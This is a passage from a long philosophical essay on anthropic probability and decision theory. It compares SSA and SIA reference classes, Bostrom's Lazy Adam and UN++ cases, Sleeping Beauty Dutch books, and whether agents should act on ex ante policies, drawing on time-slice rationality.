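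But Bostrom has to put the men with black and white beards in a single class to get 2/3, even though they know their labels too. He mentions one way to justify treating the two cases differently. A person in room 7 can deduce how the coin landed, while a man with a white beard is still unsure which theory is true. Perhaps a class should contain only observers who are applying the same rule to the same kind of problem. Bostrom leaves this as a suggestion, since it is hard to say when two people are applying the same rule.

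The choice of reference class matters even in simple cases. Suppose nine cleaners work in the corridor whichever way the coin lands. If they belong to the class, 1 of the 10 observers wakes in a room on heads, and 10 of the 19 do on tails. For a person who wakes in a room, wide SSA then gives tails a probability of 100/119, or about 84%. If the cleaners don't belong, the probability is 1/2. With a million cleaners in the class, it would be almost exactly SIA's 10/11.

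Nothing about the coin or the rooms determines whether the cleaners belong in the reference class, so *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* calls the reference class ad hoc. Bostrom concedes that the choice probably has a subjective element. He compares it to the probabilities people assign before they have any evidence, on which reasonable people can also differ. The comparison is fair, but SSA requires a reference class in addition to those probabilities, and SIA does not.

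### A deer for Adam

In the cases so far, the coin lands before anyone wakes. Bostrom's more troubling cases, first published in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), concern events that haven't happened yet.

In Lazy Adam, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world. They have a foolproof way of producing a child, and they know that if they have one, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily, the chance of this happening is one in ten thousand.

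Suppose that without the deer there will be two billion people in all, and that the reference class contains all of them. The chance that a random member of the class would be one of the first two people is then one in a billion. If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people, and the chance is 1. So the weights are:

deer: 1/10,000 × 1

no deer: 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000

By the same reasoning as in room 1, with the deer in place of heads, the deer is about 100,000 times as likely to appear as not, so Adam can rest and wait for it. He can also repeat this, though to rely on it ten times he would have to intend to have about 10⁴⁰ offspring. SIA and the minimal class leave the chance of the deer appearing at one in ten thousand.

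People might conceivably carry out Bostrom's other main case. In 2100 an all-powerful world government, UN++, learns that several gamma-ray bursts each have a 90% chance of hitting human settlements. It decides to build enough space colonies, for every burst that happens, to multiply the number of humans who ever live by some large factor. For a single possible burst and a factor of 1,000, wide SSA gives the burst a weight of 0.9/1,000 and its absence a weight of 0.1, so the government can be 99% confident that the burst won't happen.

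In the leg-cutting case, the agent's own existence was at stake, and she was asked to make a sacrifice for it. Adam's existence is secure, but whether billions of other people will exist depends on his choice. He might care nothing about them and still think he has found a way to get a free meal.

### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom denies that Adam gains any power over deer. He argues that the intention is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. He also distinguishes the probability of a deer *given* that Adam forms the intention from what *would* happen if he formed it. To judge what would happen, Bostrom follows the philosopher David Lewis and considers the possible world most like ours in which Adam does form the intention. That world has the same laws of nature and the same history up to that moment, so deer wander about as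 they do here and almost certainly none would come.

We know this partly because our own existence shows that Adam had descendants. Adam doesn't have that evidence, so if he uses the wide reference class, it would be rational for him to expect the deer, though he would almost certainly be wrong.

Bostrom doesn't count this against SSA, because any rule for reasoning with probabilities misleads a few people in unusual positions, such as the ten prisoners in red cells, who also lose their bets. He adds that anyone who accepts SSA should think it extremely unlikely that UN++ will ever carry out its plan. If it did, either the bursts would mysteriously fail to happen or we would be among the very first of an enormous number of humans, and both are improbable under SSA.

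Adelstein replies that the complaint is that Adam's confidence in the deer is unjustified, not that it would mislead him. A theory that told people who feel lucky to be 90% confident of heads would be bad even if some of them won, because feeling lucky doesn't justify that much confidence. Adam's confidence seems just as unjustified. This reply succeeds against the comparison with the dungeon, because the unlucky prisoners were reasoning well from facts about how many cells were blue, while the two sides disagree about whether Adam is reasoning well. Bostrom finds the advice to Adam deeply counterintuitive and says this is why he went on to look for a more flexible theory.

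Whether Adam should *act* on his belief depends on his decision theory. An EDT agent who uses wide SSA has a reason to form the intention, because forming it makes the deer probable. A CDT agent has no such reason if she thinks her intention has no effect on deer. An FDT agent would presumably agree with her, because no deer computes her decision function. But Bostrom points out a complication for CDT, which is that someone might count a long enough run of coincidences between UN++'s list and the missing bursts as causation. In that case, if the government expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think the plan will work and so should adopt it, but if it expects not to, it has reason to think the plan would fail. Either choice then supports itself, much as choosing either box did for the CDT agent in Bomb.

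Adelstein thinks that SIA's own surprising conclusions are more acceptable because they concern the past. Someone who uses SIA might conclude that an old poker game produced a string of royal flushes if she knew that the universe would otherwise have stayed small. This is like inferring from present evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Adelstein argues that a future event, by contrast, can't explain evidence one already has, so its probability shouldn't depend on what it would lead to.

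This seems right about the deer, whose arrival nobody had forecast, but it isn't true of every future event. The leg-cutting predictor creates people because of what they are going to do, so a person's existence is evidence about a choice she hasn't made yet.

### Predicting one's own choice

Adelstein also discusses a reply by Milan Ćirković, who suggests that if Adam rejects SIA, he should expect never to get into these situations. For instance, when the serpent tells him that sex won't lead to pregnancy, he should expect not to have sex. Adelstein finds it strange that Adam should predict his own behaviour from how many descendants it would produce.

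Someone Prometheus created has a more ordinary reason to predict her own behaviour. Nearly everyone he created does what he wanted, because he picked them for it. If she is undecided, she can use this fact as a student might use the pass rate for her course. She doesn't need to choose between SIA and SSA to do so, because all three rules give the same answer if she knows how many people of each type exist.

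A class used to predict one's own choice has a different purpose from SSA's reference class. In the building, wide SSA requires a person in room 1 to keep counting people she knows she isn't. But when she predicts her own choice, she wants to know how people like her behave, so she should narrow the group as she learns more about herself.

Aris Katsaris would take the million dollars, though nearly all of Prometheus's other creations mutilate themselves. He considered only his own case and put the probability that he takes the money at about 1.

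Katsaris may be too sure that he will take the money. By his own figures, about 10,000 people mutilate themselves for every one who takes it. Suppose that everyone who takes the money felt certain beforehand that they would, and so did 1% of those who mutilate themselves. Then 100 people felt certain and were wrong for every one who felt certain and was right, so Katsaris should give himself only a 1 in 101 chance of taking the money. His certainty makes taking it more likely than not only if fewer than one in 10,000 of those who mutilate themselves had felt the same certainty.

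So his knowledge of himself doesn't automatically override the statistics. It does so when it already includes everything that connects being created with what he will do. If K is what he knows about himself, the condition is

P(takes the money | K, created) = P(takes the money | K)

For example, suppose Prometheus had judged embryos only by how squeamish they would become. Once Katsaris has noticed how squeamish he is, the fact that Prometheus created him gives him no further evidence. But if Prometheus foresaw his entire deliberation, including how it would end, then Prometheus knew something that Katsaris doesn't know until he decides. Until he decides, the fact that Prometheus created him is evidence that he will change his mind.

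Even when the statistics apply, they only predict a choice, without showing that it is right. Someone who is 99% sure that she will choose to have her legs amputated might sensibly look for a surgeon before she finishes deliberating, but she could still conclude that she ought to keep her legs.

### A selfish reason to count

An agent's beliefs about how many others exist can affect what she should do even if she is selfish and can't change the number. Suppose the building with the numbered rooms has enough food to last one person ten days, and its outer door will open after five. If the coin landed heads, she can eat as much as she likes. If it landed tails, ten people will share the food, and it will run out after a day unless they ration it. She can't change how many people the machine created, and she may not care whether the others eat, but she still needs to decide whether to ration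 her own food. When she wakes, she should consider a shortage ten times as likely as not under SIA, and as likely as not under SSA. If she then learns that she is in room 1, the probability of a shortage falls to 1/11 under wide SSA.

The irrelevance claim, taken literally, is therefore false. An existing agent should take into account how many others exist whenever the number affects what her acts will do for her. A CDT agent can still ignore whether an act would be a *sign* of a larger or smaller number, which is why she doesn't try Adam's way of hunting. In the leg-cutting case as described, her payoffs are the same whether the predictor created ten other people or ten million. So omnizoid can consistently hold that her existence is strong evidence that many other people exist but gives her no reason to cut.

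## Bets that look good to each copy and bad beforehand

Under SIA, an agent's existence is evidence for worlds that contain many others like her. Under EDT, her choice is evidence of what those others choose. An agent who uses both can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money, even though each bet looks good to her when she takes it.

### Sleeping Beauty

The usual example comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) reviews it. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. She never remembers an earlier waking, and nothing in the room shows what day it is. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed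 heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake whichever way the coin landed. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. The problem resembles the building with numbered rooms, except that it involves two wakings of one person instead of ten people. If we count each waking as an observer, SIA gives 1/3 and SSA with the minimal reference class gives 1/2.

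Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one and that together lose her money whatever happens. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out a pair that Rachael Briggs discussed in 2010, in which *e* is some small positive amount:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet, on Sunday | 15 + 2*e* | −15 + *e* |
| Second bet, at each waking | −20 + *e* | 5 + *e* |
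| Total if she takes every bet | −5 + 3*e* | −5 + 3*e* |

The total for tails includes the second bet twice. If *e* is ten cents, Beauty loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 3*e*/2 and everyone takes it. On waking, agents value the second bet differently:

EDT with SIA: 1/3 × (−20 + *e*) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + *e*) = 5*e*/3

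CDT with SIA: 1/3 × (−20 + *e*) + 2/3 × (5 + *e*) = −10/3 + *e*

EDT with the minimal class: 1/2 × (−20 + *e*) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + *e*) = −5 + 3*e*/2

The EDT agents count the winnings on tails twice because a Beauty who accepts now will also accept, or has already accepted, on the other day. The CDT agent ignores the other day because nothing she does now affects it. Only the EDT agent who uses SIA takes the second bet, and she loses.

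*Ex ante*, the policy of always taking the second bet is worth −5 + 3*e*/2. The EDT agent with the minimal class calculates the same value on waking. The CDT agent calculates two-thirds of that value, because it is valuing a single bet and Beauty wakes one and a half times on average. Both values are negative, so both agents refuse the bet, as would an FDT agent comparing the two policies.

### Counting the same wakings twice

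Let N be the number of times Beauty wakes in a given world. An EDT agent multiplies the payoff of a bet by N, because she expects to take it N times. An agent who uses SIA multiplies the probability of that world by N. The *ex ante* value of always taking the bet includes only one factor of N. So an EDT agent who uses SIA counts the wakings twice, first as evidence about the coin and then as times she will make the same choice. On tails, where she wakes twice, she weights the bet by a factor of four instead of two.

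It is also possible to count the wakings too few times. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book in 2004 that catches a CDT agent who is a halfer. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her one that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If she buys everything, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. This is how the four kinds of agent value the bets on waking:

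| Agent | Times she counts the wakings | Briggs's bet | Hitchcock's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | twice | 5*e*/3 | −10 |
| CDT with SIA | once | −10/3 + *e* | −10/3 |
| EDT with the minimal class | once | −5 + 3*e*/2 | −5 |
| CDT with the minimal class | never | −15/2 + *e* | 0 |

The agent in the last row is indifferent to Hitchcock's bet, so she will take it if the bookmaker improves it even slightly. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, accepts that a halfer who follows CDT falls for Hitchcock's bets and concludes that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

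Someone can face a sure loss without having reasoned badly. Hitchcock described a pair of bets that guarantees a thirder a loss, but the bookmaker must offer the second bet only on Monday. If Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she refuses. If she doesn't, the bookmaker is exploiting information she lacks. Hitchcock's bets against halfers and Briggs's bets avoid this problem, because a bookmaker who slept and forgot along with Beauty could still offer them.

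Conitzer explains what has gone wrong from the point of view of a thirder who follows CDT. On this view, EDT agents are wrong to multiply the payoff and halfers are wrong not to multiply the probability, but the two mistakes cancel in an EDT agent who is a halfer. That agent could just as well say that thirders and CDT agents make the mistakes. The bets show which pairs of rules work together, but not which of the two good pairs is correct.

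### The calculator

Double counting can happen without memory loss or uncertainty about the number of copies. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes an example by Paul Christiano, in which he initially thinks a mathematical statement X is 50% likely. A calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time then reports that X is true. He thinks he should now clearly bet as if X were 99% likely.

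But suppose that N people like him, spread across a very large universe, each have such a calculator and face the same bet, and that he cares equally about everyone's winnings. The bet pays $1 if X is true and costs $999 if it is false, so to someone who is 99% sure of X it is a terrible bet. If X is true, 0.99N of these people see the correct report, and if X is false, 0.01N of them see the same report in error. An EDT agent who has already raised his probability for X to 99% values accepting at:

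0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $999 ≈ $0.88N

He accepts. *Ex ante*, the policy of taking the bet whenever the calculator reports that X is true is worth:

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $999 = −$4.50N

He has counted the calculator's reliability twice, once in his probability for X and once in the number of people who bet with him. He would therefore stake up to $9,801 to win $1, although a 99% probability justifies staking only $99.

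With the minimal reference class, he bets correctly but reaches the strange conclusion that the calculator's report gave him no information about X. Some people see this report whether or not X is true, so his probability for X stays at 50%. He then refuses to stake more than $99, exactly as he would if he trusted the calculator. Christiano is willing to accept something like this. He thinks that principles such as simplicity can guide the probabilities an EDT agent starts from, but that the agent should not update them on observations.

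*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that this makes beliefs depend on a theory of choice. Someone who can't decide between CDT and EDT would have to be unsure how far to trust a calculator, even though how to choose has nothing to do with how calculators work. This is a good reason not to adjust beliefs just to make EDT give sensible answers, but it doesn't make a $999 stake sensible. Someone could keep the 99% credence and give up EDT instead.

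The post also defends the double count itself. It argues that if one world is more likely than another and also contains more people whose choices are correlated with yours, there is no principled objection to taking both facts into account. An agent who accepts this defence will act against her own best *ex ante* policy. The post allows this because it holds that *ex ante* losses don't matter to someone who never had a chance to commit herself.

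### Which beliefs suit which choice rule

Briggs proved that CDT agents who are thirders and EDT agents who are halfers are both safe from Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and similar cases. A result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer covers a wider range of decisions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate and prove it again. It concerns the policies that an agent can stick to, meaning those she sees no reason to abandon while she expects to follow them:

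- An EDT agent with the minimal class can stick to any policy that is best *ex ante*.
- A CDT agent with SIA can stick to any policy that such an EDT agent can stick to.

(Tewolde and colleagues call the first belief rule generalized double halving.)

When an EDT agent with the minimal class finds herself in a situation, she rules out the possible histories in which she never gets there and divides the probabilities of the rest by the total probability of getting there. Her choice in that situation can't affect whether she reaches it, so she divides by the same number whatever she does. The act that was best beforehand is therefore still best.

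Neither part holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses L, C or R and may later face the same choice again without knowing it is the second time. A choice between X and Y can follow. She wins 5 if she chooses L, then R, then X, and 1 if she chooses R the first time and then Y. Suppose she expects to choose C whenever she faces the first choice, and X if she reaches the choice between X and Y. She can't win the 5 by changing just one choice, so a CDT agent with SIA sees no reason to change. An EDT agent expects that if she changes one choice between L, C and R, she will change the other in the same way. She sees that randomising evenly between L and R would win the 5 a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 5/4.

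Even the EDT agent can get stuck with a worse policy. If she expects to choose R and then Y, she wins 1. The better policy requires her to change her plans for both kinds of choice, but she considers changing only one kind at a time. This can't happen in Sleeping Beauty's second bet, where every waking looks the same, so an EDT agent with the minimal class can stick only to the best policies.

In a series of separate bets, a thirder who follows CDT always follows the best policy, rather than merely being able to. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that she maximises her *ex ante* payoff whenever the total payoff is the sum of what each decision earns. A halfer who follows CDT may not, because she gives too little weight to coin tosses that lead to many wakings. The thirder is therefore safe from Dutch books if she knows in advance which bets she will face,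 if accepting a bet changes neither her later wakings nor the outcomes of other bets, and if she gets the same offer on all wakings she can't tell apart.

These results measure success *ex ante*, or beforehand. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that this is the better standard for AI systems and teams, and notes a technical advantage. An agent who judges her choices from within a situation needs beliefs about being there, even if her policy ensures that she never will be. If she judges them *ex ante*, she doesn't need those beliefs, because her choices in a situation she never reaches make no difference.

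Oesterheld and Conitzer's result also depends on who the copies are and what they want. As Cooper and colleagues describe the setting, anything that depends non-causally on the agent's choice does so through exact copies of her. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* reads the proof about EDT as requiring that others have exactly the agent's evidence if and only if they act exactly as she does, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own.

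### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer devised a case in which an agent expects to make the same decision in situations she can tell apart. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of any earlier waking. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The table shows what she gains if she takes every bet:

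| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bet on Sunday | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet on Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Bet on Tuesday | none | 9 | 9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out only the last column, and each of the other three contains exactly one waking in a white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each of those three columns has a probability of 1/3. A CDT agent expects to get back 2/3 × 33 = 22 from a bet that costs 24, so she refuses it.

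An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would accept in a black one too, since nothing but the colour differs. She values accepting at:

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

So she accepts, although always accepting this bet loses 3 on average, judged beforehand. She wakes in a black room at some point in three of the four columns, but accepting there loses money only in the last. She has ruled out that column because her present room is white. So when she thinks about black rooms, she counts all the gains from accepting and none of the losses.

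She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer admits this could be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that separate parts of her brain handle the two decisions. But the scan could instead have shown that colour has no influence on how she decides. Even imperfect evidence leads her to accept, as long as accepting in a white room, rather than refusing, raises the probability that she accepts in a black one by more than a third.

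The argument also works without memory loss. Another version has two psychological twins, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black. They can't communicate, and they bet from a joint account whose value both want to maximise. If both follow EDT, each values the bet at 4 and takes it, and together they lose 2. Conitzer notes that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when two people share it, but adds that these two, unlike the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, want exactly the same thing.

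These bets cause more trouble for EDT than Briggs's did, because switching from SIA to the minimal class no longer helps. Ruling out a world that contains no white room is enough to make the agent accept a bad bet. If she didn't update at all, she would refuse, because she would still count the black room in which she loses. Conitzer grants that the argument doesn't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something like a brain lesion or a demon's decision, where no similar agent faces the same bet.

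### Red jackets

An appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives another counterexample, which reverses the relation between evidence and choice. Ten people enter a room, and God picks one of them at random. God then tosses a fair coin and puts a red jacket on that person if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. They can't see each other. They have the same evidence and think the same thoughts, but unconscious differences might still lead them to decide differently.

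Before the coin toss, each person has a 10% chance of getting a jacket on heads and is certain to get one on tails. The policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 1, which is negative when C is below 9.

Someone gets a red jacket however the coin lands, so an agent who uses the minimal class still gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she sees that her own jacket is red. Suppose she expects *k* more of the other nine to accept on tails if she accepts than if she refuses, and she cares about their money as much as her own. She then accepts when C is above *k*. If everyone is sure to decide alike, *k* is 9 and she gets the right answer. If their choices are only loosely connected, *k* is smaller, and she accepts some deals that are bad beforehand.

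Under SIA, she gives heads a probability of 1/11. The table shows how large C must be before each kind of agent accepts:

| Agent | Everyone decides alike (*k* = 9) | Loosely connected (*k* = 4) | Unconnected (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with the minimal class | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| EDT with SIA | 99 | 49 | 9 |
| CDT with SIA | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An EDT agent with the minimal class relies on the connection between people's choices to count the other jackets, so she counts too few of them when the connection is weak. An EDT agent with SIA counts too many when the choices are connected, so she turns down excellent deals. A CDT agent with SIA counts the jackets entirely through her beliefs, so the strength of the connection doesn't matter.

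The post acknowledges that it has no peer-reviewed argument to cite for cases like this, and one can reasonably doubt that people who share all their evidence and deliberate identically could decide differently. But an agent who cares only about her own money gives no weight to what the others lose, so she behaves as though *k* were 0 even if everyone is certain to decide alike. If she follows EDT with the minimal class, she accepts any deal with a positive C, and when C is below 9 the deal is bad for her *ex ante* as well.

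### Copies in the leg-cutting case

Double counting also causes trouble in a creation case. Take again the perfect predictor who runs one simulation of each candidate, with a model that has the same evidence as the created person and wants that person's life to go well. An EDT agent considers what follows if every instance of her cuts with probability *q*. With the minimal class, she values the policy at *q* × (100 − 60*q*), which is its *ex ante* value. With SIA, she gives double weight to the possibility that the predictor created someone, because it contains two instances of her, and values the policy at

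2*q*/(1 + *q*) × (100 − 60*q*)

This is highest when *q* is about 0.63. She is then 78% confident that the predictor creates someone, although the *ex ante* chance is 63%.

| Agent | Probability of cutting | *Ex ante* value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.83 | 41.7 |
| EDT with the minimal class | 0.83 | 41.7 |
| CDT with the minimal class | 0.88 | 41.5 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.63 | 39.3 |

The EDT agent with SIA does worse than someone who simply always cuts, whose policy is worth 40.

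An EDT agent with the minimal class keeps her legs if the predictor uses no model, or uses one that doesn't share her evidence, like any EDT agent who takes her existence as known. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result doesn't apply to her, because in this case whether she ever faces the saw depends on whether she would use it.

Whether an agent should consider the number of her copies when she chooses therefore depends partly on whether her beliefs already account for it. Someone who accepts SIA, as omnizoid does, and decides by CDT has already counted her copies in forming her beliefs, so to that extent she can ignore them when she chooses. But an agent who also leaves them out of her beliefs, because she thinks other instances don't matter to someone who already exists, will accept Hitchcock's bets and lose money. Beauty has to care about that loss because she pays for the bets on both days,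 whereas people whom a predictor creates separately may have no shared interest.

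## Judging a choice from a time before the agent existed

Beauty was awake on Sunday, so she once held the probabilities that make Briggs's pair of bets look foolish. A person created by the leg-cutting predictor already exists by the time she can think about anything, so she never held the probabilities that make cutting look wise. Cutting beats keeping by 39.6 to 1 only in a calculation she was never in a position to make, and it is hard to see why that calculation should bind her.

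### Separability and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers have long argued about a similar question for agents who do have a past. An agent makes a plan, chance settles some things, and she reaches a point where the plan requires her to act. *Separability* is the principle that she should choose as she would if the problem had begun at that point, so that only what can still happen matters. The economist Peter Hammond built a principle of this kind into his defence of maximising expected utility.

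Another economist, Mark Machina, objected with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one directly. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she can either give the treat to his sister or toss a coin, and she has always said she prefers to toss. If only what can still happen matters, she should toss again, and keep tossing for as long as the losing child complains. Machina thought she could sensibly refuse, because her son has already had his chance.

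The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out even when one would choose differently if starting afresh. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that she would abandon such a plan, so she either settles for a worse one that she will keep to or spends resources on a device that forces her to follow the best one. McClennen argued that a resolute chooser avoids these losses.

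An agent who maximises expected utility can usually satisfy both principles, because in ordinary problems the plan that is best beforehand already includes the best choice at each later point, as with Demski's sandwiches. The principles conflict in Machina's example because of what the mother wants, and in the transparent-box problem because a predictor has responded to what the agent would do. But even McClennen's advice doesn't imply that the created person should cut, because a resolute chooser sticks to a plan she has adopted, and the created person never adopted one.

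### Three agents with different pasts

Parfit's hitchhiker did have an earlier point at which to plan, while she was stranded in the desert and the driver was forecasting whether she would pay him in town. Suppose he wants $100, her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, dying is worth nothing, and he is right 99% of the time. In the desert, the two policies are worth:

pay: 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901

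refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

In town, she is safe whether or not she pays, and paying makes her $100 poorer. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse to pay, just as they take both transparent boxes. But in the desert, either agent would sign an enforceable contract to pay, because it would raise her expected payoff by $979,901.

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. If Omega never errs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent then learns that the coin landed tails. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here, because their followers refuse when Omega asks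 but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

The hitchhiker who pays has already had her lift, but someone who pays Omega gets nothing, because she could have won the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. She may also have had no chance to commit to paying before the toss, since Omega could have tossed the coin before she was born. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares its position to the claim that an agent who can commit in advance should commit to paying, while one who is "born into" the problem should refuse.

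| Case | Could she have bound herself earlier? | Has she gained from being someone who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | yes, in the desert | yes, she got a lift |
| Counterfactual mugging, with warning | yes, before the toss | no |
| Counterfactual mugging, from birth | no | no |
| Leg-cutting | no | yes, she exists |

The middle column shows the difference omnizoid noticed between the hitchhiker and a created person. To see how much it matters, suppose the hitchhiker is unconscious in the desert and the driver forecasts her behaviour from her diary. She wakes in town, hears the story, and finds $100 in her pocket. She existed at the earlier time but could do nothing then, and it is hard to see how merely having existed could give her a reason to pay. An opportunity to bind herself might matter more, but only if she had used it. If she could have signed a contract but didn't,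 she would be in town with $100 and no contract, just like the hitchhiker who was unconscious.

Because the created person has no past, she can't justify cutting as keeping a commitment. This is a problem for *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which traces these puzzles to a consideration outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". But FDT doesn't require a past self to cooperate with. An FDT agent pays the driver even if she was unconscious in the desert, provided that his forecast depended on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to the commitments it would have been rational to make, but nobody can make a commitment before she exists, so in a creation case their followers have to defend the *ex ante* standard in some other way.

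### Earlier selves as other people

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (Anthony DiGiovanni) argues that an agent should commit herself when she can and otherwise choose the best act available. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, and she wakes up believing that the second bet is worth taking, she should take it, even though the two bets together guarantee a loss. DiGiovanni sees no inconsistency in this, because EDT ranks only the available acts and a commitment makes some acts unavailable. He doesn't count a loss as an objection to her choice if it is visible only from a perspective she doesn't occupy when she chooses.

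DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* bases this on what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book, identifies two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that, when you work out what you ought to think now, you should treat your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times just as you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden's article *Time-slice rationality* (*Mind*, 2015) therefore replaces the usual rule for revising beliefs over time with a rule about what to believe given your present evidence.

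On this view, the hitchhiker in the desert and the hitchhiker in town are two decision-makers who want mostly the same things. The first can force the second to pay if she has the means. But her intention to pay doesn't oblige the second to do so, any more than one person's support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Two people can together cause a loss without either choosing badly, and DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of one person at two times.

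DiGiovanni thinks most everyday cases of carrying out an intention are different. Usually nothing relevant changes between forming the intention and acting on it, or the intention itself determines what happens next. Sometimes the person has separate reasons to follow through when the time comes. Someone who has dragged herself to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine that working himself up to leave money in a transparent box would make him feel worse about taking it.

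Joe Carlsmith argues that in the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay, and he asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a comparison. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver, and he demands that she burn $5. He is frail and can do nothing if she refuses. You are already safe, so she seems to have no reason to burn the money.

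The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because the driver's decision to rescue you didn't depend on a prediction about your mother. If he would have left you to die had he expected her to refuse, then whether she should burn the $5 would be as hard a question as the original one. The comparison does show that sharing the earlier self's goals doesn't by itself give someone a reason to pay.

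Podgorski (2016) objects to Hedden's view in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. The paper accepts that one's other selves should count as other people do, but argues that some requirements of rationality govern processes, which take time. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that the challenge might justify requirements on processes such as reasoning, but that these would derive from more basic requirements that apply at single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) also objects to Hedden's view, arguing that at least one requirement spans time, namely to fill in the details of one's partial plans.

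Even if these critics are right, their argument supports the hitchhiker's case more than the created person's. A requirement to complete a plan, or to reason well from one state to the next, needs an earlier state to start from. If the created person has lived for a while before she meets the saw, she has earlier states too, but she already exists in all of them, so she never made a plan based on probabilities that allowed for her not existing.

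### Committing from now on

A commitment can also come too late, and CDT and EDT disagree about when. Suppose Omega tossed its coin and made its prediction yesterday but hasn't told anyone the result. A CDT agent has no reason to bind herself to pay now, because she can't affect the prediction. An EDT agent still gives heads a probability of ½, and she binds herself because doing so is good evidence that Omega predicted she would pay. It becomes too late for her only when she learns how the coin landed. For the created person, it is too late on either theory, because she has known that she exists for as long as she has been able to commit to anything.

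DiGiovanni cites a forum post by Fallenstein, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*. An agent who expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow would rewrite herself today into someone who pays. So if her decision theory implies that she should refuse tomorrow, it also implies that she should abandon it today. This explains why an agent might act on old probabilities without assuming that they have any authority of their own.

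But it covers only cases in which someone once had a reason to rewrite herself. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago, and on heads it would have turned the sky green. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, which is enough to know that the coin landed tails, so nobody ever had a reason to become someone who pays in this case. The created person has likewise always had the evidence of her own existence, so at no point in her life could she have expected to gain by turning herself into a cutter.

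Fallenstein later gave up this restriction, partly because a predictor can forecast people who never exist. If the coin had landed heads, nobody would have lived under a blue sky, but Omega's payout would still have depended on what such a person would do. Omega would have predicted that she would think "the sky is blue, so there is nothing to gain by paying" and refuse, and everyone under the green sky would have lost the reward. Like the example of the models that feel nothing, this shows that the disposition to refuse can lead to a worse outcome, but not that someone who really sees a blue sky is wrong about the coin.

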